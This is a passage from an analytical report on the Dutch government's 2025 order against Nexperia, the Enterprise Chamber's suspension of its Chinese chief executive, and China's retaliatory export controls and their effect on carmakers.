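The Goods Availability Act could be used quickly and in secret, and it left ownership and daily production alone. But there was no precedent for using it, and Beijing might see the move as a political attack. Zhang might also disobey an order. Nanninga, an MP for the right-wing party JA21, asked how an order could stop someone from sending knowledge to China. Karremans compared the company to a car whose driver wanted to turn left. He could order the driver to go straight on and punish him for turning, but only the court could replace him.

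He still thought the order would have worked, because Zhang needed other directors and staff to carry out his plans, the order bound all of them, and disobedience was a crime. Inspectors could also step in themselves, and foreign governments could help stop machines from being moved. He added that no further transfers took place between the order and Zhang's suspension, but the court suspended Zhang only a day after the order, so this is weak evidence that the order worked.

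Karremans mentioned nationalisation and constitutional emergency powers as the only other instruments of this kind, and said he had not considered them. Two weeks later, he wrote in the answers to Verouden and colleagues that the government had examined several measures and found only the Act suitable and proportionate. He did not name the rejected measures and withheld the legal advice as classified. The claim is plausible, given how badly the Vifo Act fits, but nobody outside the government can check it.

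### How fast the ministry moved

The intervals below come mainly from the ministry's timeline.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First talks, December 2023 | First signals, 18 September 2025 | About 21 months |
| Wingtech on the US Entity List, 2 December 2024 | Order, 30 September 2025 | About 10 months |
| US warning about Zhang, June 2025 | Order | 3 to 4 months |
| First signals | Decision in principle, 25 September | 7 days |
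| Decision in principle | Order | 5 days |
| First signals | Order | 12 days |
| US publishes the affiliates rule, 29 September | Order | 1 day |
| Order | Petition and first court measures, 1 October | 1 day |
| Order | China's export measure, 4 October | 4 days |
| Order | Court confirms and extends its measures, 7 October | 7 days |
| Order | News of the order gets out, 12 October | 12 days |
| Order | First letter to parliament, 14 October | 14 days |

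The ministry dated Zhang's first suspension to 2 October in the timeline, but to 1 October in its answers of 19 December. The court also gave 1 October.

Twelve days is fast for a government using a law for the first time. The ministry spent a week checking the reports, and Karremans then consulted the prime minister, the deputy prime ministers, the ministers of foreign affairs and defence, and the state secretary for foreign trade. But the inspectors' decree was backdated to 1 August. If that date reflects real preparation, officials were thinking about the Act seven weeks before the first signals, while the talks were still going on.

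The talks had lasted more than fifty times as long as the final decision took. Kops, an MP for the far-right PVV, asked why nobody had prevented the crisis in that time. Karremans answered that the earlier worries were similar but less advanced, because nobody was moving knowledge or machines yet. That is a fair reason for not issuing an order in 2024, but it does not explain why the ministry seems to have prepared so little for the talks failing. When they failed, it already knew that the company had a Chinese owner, that the US was tightening its rules and that the most important packaging plant was in Dongguan.

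### Secrecy towards allies and parliament

Karremans told no other government before he issued the order. He said he had considered it, but every additional person who knew would have made a leak more likely, and a leak could have led Zhang to speed up the transfers. Coordination would also have taken time. Martens-America, an MP for Karremans's party, the liberal VVD, compared Dassen's wish for consultation to asking the neighbours' chat group for permission while the house was on fire. Dassen answered that European industry was now on fire as well, and that the Minister could have picked up the phone.

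On 30 September, Karremans informed Germany and the United Kingdom, partly so that their authorities could help supervise compliance in the wafer factories. The United States was told the same day because of the affiliates rule, and China because of what the ministry called a "no surprises" policy. The European Commission was told "soon after", so the Chinese government knew before it did.

The secrecy argument is strong for the days up to 30 September. Five days passed between the decision in principle and the order, and a leak in that period could have defeated the order's purpose. Once the ministry had delivered the order to Nexperia and told China about it, it had little left to hide from Zhang. For the two weeks that followed, Karremans relied on a different reason, that governments do not normally discuss individual companies. He had hoped the affair would never become public.

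It is unclear how much an earlier warning would have helped. Carmakers could not have built up months of stock in four days, but governments could have agreed on a joint position. Oualhadj, an MP for the liberal party D66, suggested that a public statement with Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, might have kept the dispute from looking like one between the Netherlands and China. Nanninga thought Karremans could have given other capitals a general warning without revealing the plan. Karremans said that support in Europe had been broad anyway, and that he and his officials had held more than 130 conversations with foreign counterparts since the case began.

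Van der Lee made the most useful proposal, which was that allies should build secure procedures for consulting each other about economic security, like those they already have for defence. Karremans agreed that governments should discuss this when no case is pending and there is no time pressure. Such a procedure would answer much of Karremans's own objection, since a few named officials with secure lines can consult within hours without involving more people.

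The government did not inform parliament of the order until 14 October, ten days after China's measure and two days after the news became public. Karremans said that he had no duty to inform MPs earlier and that ministers routinely keep such cases confidential. The timing was awkward because he was serving in a caretaker government during an election campaign. MPs asked whether he had discussed the order with the VVD's campaign team, and he said he had not.

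Some MPs received a confidential briefing on 27 November, but the chair reminded them a week later that they could not use it in the debate. Van der Lee, the Minister's most persistent critic, had stayed away so that he could speak freely. When he asked Martens-America whether the chips had really been at risk, she referred him to the Minister because her own information came from closed sessions.

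### Whether the order was still needed after the court acted

Several MPs asked why Karremans had kept the order in force for seven weeks after the judges suspended Zhang. He gave three reasons. The executives could withdraw their petition at any moment, and Zhang might then return. The suspension was also provisional. Finally, the Enterprise Chamber protects the company's interests, which might differ from the public interests the Minister had to protect.

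The first reason is weak in practice. The executives had just accused their own chief executive of stripping the company, and a withdrawal would have put them back under him. By 7 October, an outside director also had a decisive vote and an administrator held the shares. The third reason is stronger, because a court-appointed director could in principle approve a sale or closure that was good for Nexperia but bad for Europe. But the order did not stay in force for as long as that risk lasted, as this reason would have required.

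Karremans gave two different reasons for suspending the order. On 19 November he said that the company "no longer shows signs of continuing the behaviour that prompted my order", as quoted in Dutch News' *Dutch pause intervention at Nexperia after “constructive talks”* (2025). In the debate two weeks later he called the suspension a diplomatic gesture in return for China's easing of its export measure. He said he would not have made the gesture without that easing, even though he thought the court's measures had made it safe.

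Dassen asked whether an immediate gesture in October might have prevented the escalation. Karremans thought not, because the Netherlands was already in the middle of it, and the dates largely support him. China acted on 4 October, three days before the judges confirmed Zhang's suspension. To act before China did, Karremans would have had to drop the order within three days, relying on a ruling that the court had made without hearing Wingtech. Once the judges had confirmed the suspension on 7 October, he had a stronger basis for suspending the order while keeping the right to revive it, as he did six weeks later. It is hard to say whether this would have shortened the dispute, since Wingtech's main grievance was the loss of its votes, which the court controlled.

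The same uncertainty affects Van der Lee's claim that the order itself had made the conflict worse. Vermeer, an MP for the farmers' party BBB, thought it naive to believe that Beijing would have taken a Dutch court ruling more calmly. Karremans wrote in his answers to Kouwenhouven and Saris that the order was part of the reason for China's restrictions, but in the debate he said that it remained to be seen whether the reaction was due to the order.

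### Washington's role

Many people suspected that the United States had asked for the intervention. They had some reason to, because the order came on 30 September, the day after the affiliates rule came out, and Zhang, whom the Americans had wanted removed in June, was gone by October. Dassen said that anyone who read the court's account would find it almost unimaginable that the Americans had played no active part.

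Karremans denied any American pressure or involvement in the decision. In his answers to Kouwenhouven and colleagues, he wrote that earlier talks with Washington had mainly concerned Dutch worries that the affiliates rule would harm Nexperia. Those talks took place well before he had a fuller picture of Zhang's conduct. He also noted that the order was meant to keep the company running, while the rule could hold it back.

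The timeline also gives Karremans some support. The first signals arrived eleven days before the US published the rule, and he made his decision in principle four days before it. This is not conclusive, because the Dutch government had discussed the rule with the Americans and knew it might come. The contents of those conversations remain confidential. He has also not always been forthcoming about the American background. When Van der Lee noted that Karremans's introduction to the debate had left out both the listing of Wingtech and the affiliates rule, Karremans replied that he had covered them at length in his letters and timeline. But the timeline mentions the rule only once, as the reason for informing Washington, and does not mention the listing.

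There is good evidence that American policy created the situation in which Karremans issued the order, but no public evidence that the United States asked for it or knew of it beforehand. The threat of American restrictions was much of the reason for the ministry's talks and made Zhang's position harder to defend. It may also have given him a motive to move assets out of reach, although nobody has shown that it did. Van der Lee said the Americans had driven the tensions inside the company, which seems about right. Beijing may not have cared much whether the United States had ordered the decision or only caused it.

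### Signs of a late or badly prepared decision

The clearest sign that a government is acting late is that it has only drastic instruments left. By late September 2025, Karremans was choosing between an untested emergency law and, in theory, nationalisation. Dassen argued that a government that has to intervene this way is already too late. Another sign is that some of the damage has happened before the government acts. When the first reports reached the ministry, money and technology had already left the company, and the order could protect only what remained. A government is also late if the other side can finish moving assets out before anyone enforces the order. Karremans admitted that this could happen, and that machines or patents would be hard to recover once they were in China.

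Poor preparation becomes apparent after the decision. The day after the order, the state advocate, who represents the government in court, wrote to the Enterprise Chamber on behalf of Minister Karremans that swift action by the judges could prevent crucial processes, goods and knowledge from leaving Europe. Newspapers took the letter as proof that Karremans doubted his own order. He rejected this, saying it was only logical to support removing the person who posed the threat. Even by his account, the order needed help within a day from a court he did not control.

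Another risk is changing the explanation for an intervention. In its statement of 12 October, the Government of the Netherlands (2025) blamed governance shortcomings at one company. By December, Karremans was mostly defending Europe's place in a global supply chain. The two explanations are compatible, but a foreign government could easily suspect that the second was the real reason all along. Karremans's public remarks added to the problem. Less than a week before he suspended the order, he told The Guardian that he would do it all again. He later told MPs that he was very unhappy with how the interview had turned out.

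A well-prepared government also knows beforehand what would allow it to end the measure. The ministry published no conditions for lifting the one-year order early. A well-prepared government also plans for reactions it considers unlikely. Karremans had considered several scenarios and did not think an export measure against a single company was the most likely. Asked for one lesson, he said governments must also take less probable events into account.

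MPs tried to make the government better prepared for the next decision. Van Lanschot, of the Christian Democrats, asked it to identify the country's most important private economic infrastructure, perhaps as a top 100, along with the risks to each part and the tools for reducing them. Karremans agreed on condition that he could draw up a list of critical entities and share it with parliament in confidence. He also promised to evaluate how he had used the Act, though he had told MPs in November that the government was highly unlikely to use it again.

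## Replacing the management through the Enterprise Chamber

The Enterprise Chamber suspended Zhang within hours of a petition from his colleagues, and within a week it had also taken away Wingtech's votes. It did this through the inquiry procedure, an ordinary part of Dutch company law, without needing an emergency law. The court also uses this procedure in disputes between two owners of a family firm.

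### How the procedure works

An inquiry procedure begins with a petition. Shareholders with a large enough stake, trade unions with members at the company and the advocate-general can file one, and since 2013 the company itself can too. Ministers cannot, so Karremans could not bring a case.

Yuching, as Wingtech's holding company, was very unlikely to petition against Wingtech's founder, which left Nexperia itself to do so. The lawyer Onno Hennis (2025), in *Nexperia*, writes that Zhang's co-directors filed the petition on the company's behalf, while the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) attributes it to the chief legal officer. Both are probably right, with Lichtenberg signing for the two Dutch companies. Dutch law bars a director with a personal conflict of interest from the board's decision on the matter, so Zhang probably could not have blocked the petition even if he had known about it.

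The judges then ask whether there are valid reasons to doubt that the company has followed a sound policy or conducted its affairs properly. This standard is fairly low, since the petitioner must present facts serious enough to justify an investigation but does not have to prove wrongdoing. If the judges find such reasons, they may order an investigation, but they can also refuse after weighing the interests involved.

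Investigations are slow, and a company can collapse before one ends. The judges can therefore order immediate measures at any stage if the company's condition or the investigation requires them, as the government explained in a memorandum on inquiry law in the Tweede Kamer papers. They can do so even before deciding whether to investigate, if they provisionally find valid reasons for doubt. The measures can last no longer than the proceedings. Many Dutch inquiry cases end at this stage because the parties settle once a temporary director is in charge.

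If the case continues, the investigators examine the books, question the people involved and write a report, normally at the company's expense. Only then can someone ask the chamber to find mismanagement. If it does, the chamber can annul decisions, dismiss directors, appoint temporary ones or set aside parts of the company's articles for a time. A finding of mismanagement is not a criminal conviction, and it does not by itself entitle anyone to damages.

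The Nexperia case is at the investigation stage. The chamber has found valid reasons to doubt that Zhang ran the company properly, but it has not found mismanagement.

### The first week of October 2025

The petition of 1 October asked the judges to suspend Zhang, appoint an independent director and transfer Wingtech's shares in Nexperia to an independent person. The judges acted the same day, without telling Zhang or Wingtech. According to Hennis, the chamber had never before granted immediate measures ex parte, meaning without first hearing the other side. Hennis says the judges granted the whole request that day, but Nexperia's chronology dates the director's appointment and the share transfer to the second ruling, six days later.

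The judges also imposed complete secrecy on everyone involved, hoping that Nexperia, Zhang and the Minister could find a workable solution. But Wingtech is listed in Shanghai, where companies must disclose events that could move their share price, and losing control of Nexperia was plainly such an event. Wingtech published the outcome on its WeChat channel, and the chamber then lifted the secrecy order for all parties.

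The judges held an emergency hearing on 6 October and gave a reasoned ruling the next day. According to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025), the ruling's central, provisional conclusion was that there were valid reasons to doubt sound management under Zhang. Loyens & Loeff also list rulings of 8 and 13 October. The 13 October ruling probably lifted the secrecy, since the news had come out the day before.

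### The wafer orders

The most concrete accusation against Zhang concerned WSS, a struggling wafer manufacturer in Shanghai. Caixin Global's *Wingtech, Nexperia Lock Horns in Amsterdam Court Over Control Fight* (2026) identifies WSS as Shanghai Dingtai Jiangxin Technology, a private firm owned by Zhang, and BUREN also places it outside the Wingtech group. Taylor Wessing, however, calls it a sister company of Nexperia, which suggests that it belonged to Wingtech.

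Zhang had Nexperia order about $200 million worth of wafers from WSS, according to the Dutch newspaper NRC and other press reports on the October ruling. Hennis gives the amount as about €200 million, which was then worth about $235 million. The dollar figure is more likely to be correct, because Nexperia reports its revenue in dollars and the chip industry generally sets its prices in them.

According to press reports, Nexperia needed $70 million to $80 million worth of WSS wafers in 2025. On those figures, Zhang ordered at least two and a half times what the company could use, and the surplus was at least $120 million, or about 6 per cent of its 2024 revenue. A finished wafer carries the circuits of a particular product, so a manufacturer cannot turn surplus wafers into something else if customers do not want that product.

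According to Hennis, the judges thought Zhang was using the orders to cover WSS's losses. His shareholdings gave him a reason to do so. Hennis puts Zhang's stake in Wingtech at 15 per cent, so if Nexperia pays WSS $100 for wafers it will never use, Wingtech's shareholders bear the loss and Zhang's share is $15. If he owns WSS outright, he gains from the deal as long as the wafers cost WSS less than $85 to make, and a half-empty factory can make one more wafer at little extra cost.

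The other $85 of the loss falls on Wingtech's remaining shareholders, including Chinese state funds. If the accusation is true, Zhang took from his own investors, most of them presumably Chinese, so this isn't really a case of China taking from Europe.

Wingtech defended the partnership as a strategic way to secure wafer capacity that Nexperia lacked, Caixin Global reports. The WSS factory processes wafers 300 millimetres across, while Hamburg uses 200-millimetre ones. The larger wafers have more than twice the area, so each yields more than twice as many chips, usually at a lower cost per chip. Chip companies also often commit to large orders in advance to reserve a factory's capacity. A Nexperia chief executive with no stake in WSS might well have wanted it as a supplier.

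But this does not explain why Nexperia should order far more than it needed, or remove the conflict of interest. Zhang stood on both sides of the deal, so other directors should have decided for Nexperia whether to buy, how much and at what price. According to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, the chamber found in February 2026 that the company had handled a conflict of interest without due care, a narrower finding than its provisional view the previous October. The judges could reach that conclusion without deciding whether WSS was a good supplier. The investigators can compare the orders with Nexperia's sales forecasts and the prices with those of other factories. These comparisons should show whether Zhang was building up a second source of wafers or rescuing his own company.

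### Broken promises and dismissed managers

The other main reason for doubt was how Zhang governed Nexperia. The company had not set up the supervisory board it had promised the Dutch State. Breaking a promise to a ministry does not necessarily harm a company, but this one was meant to protect Nexperia from the American restrictions, so Zhang was arguably exposing the company to them by abandoning the plan.

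The judges also saw signs that he had changed the company's strategy without internal consultation as the sanctions approached. He restricted the powers of European managers and announced their dismissal. BUREN adds that he transferred authority over the bank accounts from the chief financial officer and others to proxies. He also bypassed the works council, the elected body that Dutch companies must consult on important decisions.

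The dismissals came shortly before the petition, so Zhang's accusers were also trying to save their own positions, and their account deserves some caution. But wafer orders and bank mandates leave written records, so the judges were not relying only on the executives' memories. Zhang's lawyers could challenge those records at the hearing on 6 October.

Taylor Wessing reports that Nexperia later also suspended a human resources employee whom it suspected of acting as a front man for Zhang. The employee sued to return to work, but a judge of the Gelderland District Court decided that the company's reasons for the suspension outweighed the employee's interest in returning.

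Karremans had accused Zhang of moving money, technology and production equipment out of the group. The Court of Appeal's summary of the February ruling does not mention any transfer of patents or machines, so the public findings support the Minister's claim about money better than his claim about technology.

### What the three measures changed

| Measure | Before | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
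| Suspension of Zhang | He was chief executive and a director of both Dutch companies | He cannot act for either company, and Tilger runs the business |
| Temporary director | The board that Wingtech had appointed took the decisions | Dierick has a casting vote, so he can settle any disagreement on either board |
| Transfer of the shares | Yuching could appoint and dismiss directors | Croiset van Uchelen votes all the shares but one |

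No single measure would have been enough. Yuching could have called a shareholders' meeting and appointed someone loyal to Zhang if the judges had only suspended him, and Zhang would have stayed in charge until the administrator replaced him if they had only transferred the shares. Dierick's casting vote guards against deadlock and keeps the final decision from resting with the executives who brought the case.

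Together, these measures gave the new management much more control than the order gave the Minister, Karremans, who could forbid changes but could not run the company himself. The people now in charge in Nijmegen can cancel a wafer contract, restore the chief financial officer's access to the bank accounts, hire staff, borrow money and give instructions to subsidiaries. The court appointed Dierick and Croiset van Uchelen, and they have to serve the company, so they could reject a request from the ministry that they thought would harm Nexperia.

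Like the order, though, their control does not reach the Chinese subsidiaries, whose managers ignore their instructions.

Yuching still owns the Nexperia shares, and the State has acquired nothing. The intervention was therefore not expropriation in Dutch law, although Wingtech calls it "state expropriation", according to Caixin Global. Expropriation takes property permanently in the public interest, and the constitution requires compensation. The Court of Appeal explained that the share transfer is temporary and only deprives Yuching of its majority of the votes while the case lasts. The judges left it one share so that it could attend shareholders' meetings and receive shareholder information.

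Hennis thinks the transfer may nonetheless conflict with the right to property in the First Protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights. But the protocol allows states to control how owners use their property if there is a legal basis, a public interest and a fair balance between that interest and the owner's. A transfer for a few months to stop a conflict of interest would probably pass this test.

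Wingtech's argument becomes stronger as time passes. Wingtech has gone more than a year without control of a company it owns, and the inquiry procedure does not compensate it. The measures have no fixed end date within the proceedings. The new management is also looking for outside investors, whose investment could permanently dilute Yuching's stake.

### Acting before hearing the other side

Zhang lost his post before he or Wingtech could be heard in court. Hennis notes that such a ruling may violate the right to a fair hearing, and BUREN reports considerable criticism of the judges' approach.

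The chamber defended itself in its later October ruling. According to Hennis's summary, American export restrictions and the Minister's order had put Nexperia in immediate danger. The company could lose crucial knowledge and might not survive. The judges therefore saw no alternative to freezing the situation until they could hold a proper hearing a few days later, with ample opportunity for defence and discussion.

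Ex parte decisions are not unusual in Dutch law. A judge can freeze a debtor's bank account without warning, because a warned debtor could empty it first. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in *Micallef v. Malta* (2009) that when an interim measure depends on speed, a court may not always be able to provide every fair-trial guarantee immediately. Similarly, if the accusations against Zhang were true, he could have used a week's notice to sign contracts, dismiss the petitioners or transfer patents.

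Five days is a short delay for a case of this size, but it gave Wingtech's lawyers very little time to prepare a defence. They had to answer accusations about contracts, bank mandates and American trade law, and the hearing fell during China's National Day holiday, when many of the people they needed would have been away. The judges could also have chosen a milder measure for the first day, such as a short ban on large transactions and dismissals. Whether that would have worked depends on whether Zhang would have obeyed it.

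The Enterprise Chamber had good reason to act without a hearing on 1 October, but that reason could justify the measures for only a few days. After that, the measures had to rest on what the judges heard from both sides, first at the hurried hearing of 6 October and then, with more time to prepare, in January.

### The hearing of January and the ruling of February 2026

The public hearing on 14 January 2026 lasted seven hours. Caixin Global reports that lawyers for the two sides accused each other of poor governance, diverting assets and sabotaging the supply chain. Nexperia had split by then, so the judges had to consider who was to blame for that as well as what Zhang had done earlier. The Chinese side complained that disrupted operations had weakened its ability to deliver finished chips. The Independent reports that headquarters accused the Chinese unit of ignoring its instructions.

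Zhang's lawyers asked the judges to lift the measures. *Court orders probe into governance at Nexperia* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that on 11 February the judges kept all three in place and ordered an investigation by two investigators. The judges reasoned that Nexperia needed calm to restore its internal relations, production and deliveries, and decisive managers who would not be held back by the quarrel with the shareholder.

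Wingtech could fairly reply that there was no rift before the judges intervened. The Chinese plants stopped taking orders from Nijmegen in October, after the court removed Zhang, so giving control back to Wingtech might have been the quickest way to reunite the company. But it would also have returned Nexperia to the people whose conduct the court was about to investigate, and rewarded the Chinese unit for refusing to cooperate. The judges could have compromised by keeping Zhang suspended and returning the votes to Yuching, but Yuching could then have used those votes to choose a board that suited Zhang.

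Global Times' *Wingtech expresses strong dissatisfaction with Amsterdam Enterprise Chamber's latest ruling* (2026) reports that Wingtech responded by calling the October decision erroneous and demanding the return of its rights as controlling shareholder. In *Update on company developments* (2026), Nexperia welcomed the ruling and pointed out that the court also had doubts about some of Wingtech's actions since October 2025.

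### The investigation and the Supreme Court appeal

The investigators are looking at the conflict of interest, the change of strategy, the treatment of the European managers and the split that followed. According to Nexperia, Yuching asked for a wider scope and got it. Yuching also asked a court in Arnhem to let it question witnesses before a possible lawsuit, and did not withdraw the request after the Enterprise Chamber ordered the investigation. Nexperia called this a "fishing expedition" meant to put pressure on its senior executives. That may be true, but Yuching also has a legitimate reason to want its own hearing, because it cannot control whom the investigators question or what they ask, and their report will be confidential unless the chamber decides otherwise.

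The Court of Appeal said in February that an investigation often takes more than six months. By early December 2026, almost ten months after the ruling, no one had announced a result. The proceedings are still open, since the chamber added new immediate measures against Wingtech on 11 November. Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reports that these include penalties of up to €300 million.

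Wingtech's appeal to the Dutch Supreme Court against the rulings of 1 October also has no known outcome. The Supreme Court reviews only whether the lower court applied the law correctly and gave adequate reasons, so it will not determine how many wafers Nexperia needed. It could decide whether the Enterprise Chamber may act ex parte and, if so, how urgent a case must be.

A victory at the Supreme Court might do little for Wingtech. The judges confirmed the measures after the hearing of 6 October and again after the one in January, so Wingtech would probably have to overturn those rulings too before it got its votes back. The appeal matters more for future cases. If the Supreme Court rejected ex parte measures in inquiry procedures, directors at other companies who wanted to stop their chief executive would have to warn him before a judge could act.

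### Whether the court and the Minister acted separately

In the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' letter of 14 October 2025, Karremans told parliament that the inquiry procedure was independent and that Nexperia employees had started it. He also explained, in a more detailed document on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's website for official publications, that Zhang's conduct had prompted both the order and the petition, but that these were separate legal procedures with different purposes.

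The judges applied a different legal test from the Minister's and had no duty to agree with him, but the State did take part in the court case. It joined as an interested party, as did Nexperia's works council. Interested parties can submit documents and argue for an outcome, but they do not decide the case. In the letter of 1 October, the state advocate had already urged the judges to act quickly. In a letter published by the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of parliament, Karremans called it logical that the State had supported the directors' requests.

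In the Tweede Kamer debate of December 2025, Dassen said that Karremans had earlier told MPs he was not involved in the proceedings, and that this now looked different. No public evidence shows that Karremans organised the petition or improperly influenced the judges. But the government was involved, because it joined the case and asked for a particular result, and Karremans would have been more convincing if he had said so from the start.

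The ministry's long talks with Nexperia had failed to change how the company was run, but they had produced promises against which the judges could measure Zhang's conduct.

The Court of Appeal stated in February 2026 that the order played no role in its decision. Yet according to Hennis, the chamber had cited the order in October 2025 as one of the reasons why Nexperia was in immediate danger. The February statement concerns the February ruling, which came after Karremans had suspended the order, so it does not show that the order was irrelevant in October.

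Wingtech can argue that the State's order contributed to the emergency, which then helped to justify a ruling that the State's own lawyer had requested. The argument has some force, but the order was only one source of the urgency. The wafer orders, the dismissals and the changes to the bank mandates all came before the State's order, and the American restrictions did not depend on it.

The best evidence of the court's independence is that the judges reviewed the case in February, almost three months after Karremans suspended the ministerial order, and still found enough reason to keep their measures against Zhang and Wingtech in place. The judges would probably have suspended Zhang even without the order, given what the executives had submitted. It is less certain that they would have done so on the first day without hearing him. The chamber had never done that before, and this time it had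 a new ministerial order and a letter from the state advocate.

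## Foreseeing and absorbing retaliation

Dutch and Chinese officials held talks on 4 October 2025, four days after the order. There, the Chinese side announced an export control measure against Nexperia that took effect the same day, according to the timeline Karremans sent to parliament (*Bedrijfslevenbeleid*, 2025). Nexperia disclosed the measure ten days later (Caixin, *China Hits Nexperia With Export Curbs After Netherlands Freezes Assets*, 2025).

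### How the licence requirement worked

China required a licence for deliveries from Nexperia's Chinese sites to customers but did not ban them outright, a difference Karremans stressed in his answers to Kouwenhouven and colleagues. The difference hardly mattered in October, because a plant could not ship without a licence and customers did not know how to get one or how long it would take. In his November letter, printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Bedrijfslevenbeleid* (2025), Karremans attributed the shortages to this uncertainty and to long processing times. News outlets such as DW called the measure an export ban, which describes the first month fairly well.

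Accounts of the Chinese export ban's scope differ. Karremans wrote that it covered all Nexperia products. Nexperia said it covered specific components and sub-assemblies made in China by the company and its subcontractors, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia CEO suspended after Dutch intervention, China exports blocked* (2025). If the ban had not covered subcontractors, Nexperia might have moved work from Dongguan to an outside packaging firm elsewhere in China.

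European wafers could still enter China, but Beijing blocked exports of the chips cut from them. The share of Nexperia's chips packaged in China determined how much of the supply Beijing could hold back. Karremans told the Tweede Kamer that China packaged and tested 70 per cent of the chips, and Malaysia and the Philippines the other 30 per cent. The head of Wingtech's chip business had given nearly the same figure for Dongguan. Techzine's *Nexperia live blog* also uses 70 per cent, but for the share of chips made in Europe.

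A licence requirement also gave Beijing more choice than a ban would have. Officials could decide which customers received chips and how quickly, without changing the rule.

### The wafer stop

The measure coincided with the split inside the company. Techzine, citing Chinese sources and Reuters, reports that by 20 October Wingtech had told employees in China to follow only local instructions. By 23 October the Chinese unit was again supplying distributors, but only for the Chinese market and only in yuan instead of foreign currencies such as dollars, as before. This arrangement gave the local managers an income that did not depend on Nijmegen.

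On 26 October, Nexperia's head office in Nijmegen stopped sending wafers to the Chinese packaging plant. Tilger, the interim chief executive, explained in a letter dated 29 October that local managers had not kept to the agreed payment terms. The Chinese unit called the stop "extremely irresponsible" and said it had enough wafers to last until the end of the year.

Stopping wafer shipments to the Chinese plant was an understandable business decision, since few suppliers would keep shipping to a buyer that does not pay and no longer recognises their authority. But it put little pressure on China, because the plant had about nine weeks of wafers while some carmakers had only a few days of chips. It also hurt Nexperia's own customers in Europe, because holding back wafers in Hamburg in October meant fewer finished chips to deliver some weeks later, with or without a Chinese licence.

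The stop on wafer exports to Dongguan appears to conflict with the Minister's order, which was still in force and, by his account, required exports to continue. The ministry may have given permission, or it may not have thought the company had to deliver without payment. Karremans has not explained this publicly.

China's measure blocked exports of finished chips from the Dongguan plant, while Nijmegen's stopped the supply of new wafers to it. When China began to grant exemptions in November, the wafer stop became the tighter limit, because the plant could package only the wafers it had in stock or could buy in China.

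Even the chips that did get out might not be usable. On 6 November, Nexperia warned customers that products from its Chinese plants dated after 13 October might not be authentic or meet its quality requirements. The Dutch headquarters had an interest in discouraging purchases from the breakaway unit, but it also could no longer inspect production there. Carmakers could not easily ignore the warning, because a faulty diode in a brake controller could lead to a recall.

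### What the shortage did to carmakers

Volkswagen announced around 31 October that it had enough Nexperia chips to keep producing normally until the end of the following week, almost five weeks after China's measure began. A few days later Sigrid de Vries of ACEA, the European carmakers' association, said that some manufacturers had only a few days' supply. Techzine puts the number of Nexperia chips in a Volkswagen at around 2,000. At Nexperia's average price of two cents each, these would cost about $40.

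Honda suffered some of the clearest losses. It stopped its plant in Celaya, Mexico, for about three weeks from 28 October and cut production in the United States and Canada. In November it estimated that the shortage would reduce its annual operating profit by about 150 billion yen, or roughly $1 billion, which is almost half of Nexperia's total revenue in 2024. In Germany, the supplier Bosch cut the hours of some workers in Salzgitter.

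Volkswagen had meanwhile found alternative suppliers to keep its lines running. Companies probably fared differently partly because some knew their supply chains better than others. Carmakers mostly buy finished controllers, so they may not know who made the diodes in them until a supplier warns of a shortage.

The shortage continued after diplomatic tensions eased. In late November, more than a week after Karremans suspended the order, Nexperia wrote in an open letter to its Chinese units that customers in several industries were reporting imminent production stops. By March 2026, carmakers had found solutions, according to the law firm CMS's *Europe's chip crisis* (2026), which still described their supply chains as fragile.

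### How exports resumed

For most of October, Beijing had the stronger position. European stocks of chips were running down, and Karremans had little to offer in return for more. He could suspend his order, but Wingtech mainly wanted its votes and its chief executive back, and only the Enterprise Chamber could restore those. The separation between Minister and court, which helped to make the intervention lawful, meant that Karremans could not offer Wingtech what it most wanted, but also that nobody could force him to concede it. He spoke to Wang Wentao, the Chinese commerce minister, on 21 October, but Beijing did not ease its restrictions afterwards.

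The United States did have something to trade, its affiliates rule, which it suspended for a year. On 1 November, the White House published a summary of a trade deal with China that included the resumption of Nexperia's exports. That day, China's commerce ministry said it would exempt qualifying shipments after reviewing each company's circumstances. It invited firms in real difficulty to contact national or local commerce offices, according to MLex's *China to grant export exemptions after company reviews following Nexperia row* (2025).

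Van der Lee, the GroenLinks-PvdA MP, told Karremans in the December debate that China had made its gesture only because of the deal between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. Karremans answered that the deal had certainly helped. The timing supports Van der Lee's view, since nearly a month of talks with The Hague and Brussels had produced no announced exemption, and China promised to grant exemptions on the day of the American deal. European diplomacy probably mattered more afterwards, in getting officials to turn a general promise into licences for particular companies.

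The change was slow and uneven:

- **4 November:** China's commerce ministry accused the Dutch of ignoring its "reasonable requests" and blamed the wafer stop for the disruption, according to MLex's *China warns Netherlands over Nexperia dispute, blames Dutch govt for chip disruption* (2025).
- **6 November:** The German car supplier Aumovio became the first to announce an exemption. Karremans said he trusted that chips would reach customers "over the coming days", in the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025).
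- **10 November:** Beijing confirmed that it had granted exemptions to some companies.
- **18 and 19 November:** Senior Dutch officials held talks in Beijing, and on the second day Karremans suspended the order.
- **26 November:** Wang and Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, agreed that the two halves of Nexperia should settle the matter themselves.

Karremans told MPs on 4 December that China's measure was still in place but that many companies reported receiving licences. At a press conference a week later, a journalist asked China's commerce ministry how it decided which companies could import the chips (MOFCOM, 2025). Beijing could tighten the supply again by refusing licences, much as Karremans could revive the order he had only suspended.

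Nijmegen's remaining leverage was its supply of wafers to the Chinese unit. In the debate, Dassen, the Volt MP, asked how long China would need to make its own. Karremans declined to answer in public, saying that doing so would not serve Dutch interests. On 22 December, Techzine reported that the Chinese unit had written to customers that it had enough wafers from Chinese sources for all of 2026. If that was true, the unit had replaced its European supplier within about eight weeks of the halt in wafer shipments, and Nijmegen had lost that leverage.

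The replacement may not have been complete. The Chinese unit had a strong incentive to reassure its customers, and in March 2026 it was still announcing small batches of one family of chips on 12-inch (300-millimetre) wafers, the size that Zhang's WSS factory processes, as a breakthrough. But the unit could manage without matching everything Hamburg made, as long as it had enough wafers to stay in business longer than European customers could wait.

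Karremans hoped to restart the exchange by having the Chinese unit guarantee payment for European wafers and Nexperia's head office in Nijmegen guarantee their delivery. This was sensible, because each side had stopped doing its part and neither wanted to resume first. But when Wingtech invited the court-appointed administrators to China in December, it said it wanted its control of the company restored before it would discuss supply.

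### Two views of export controls

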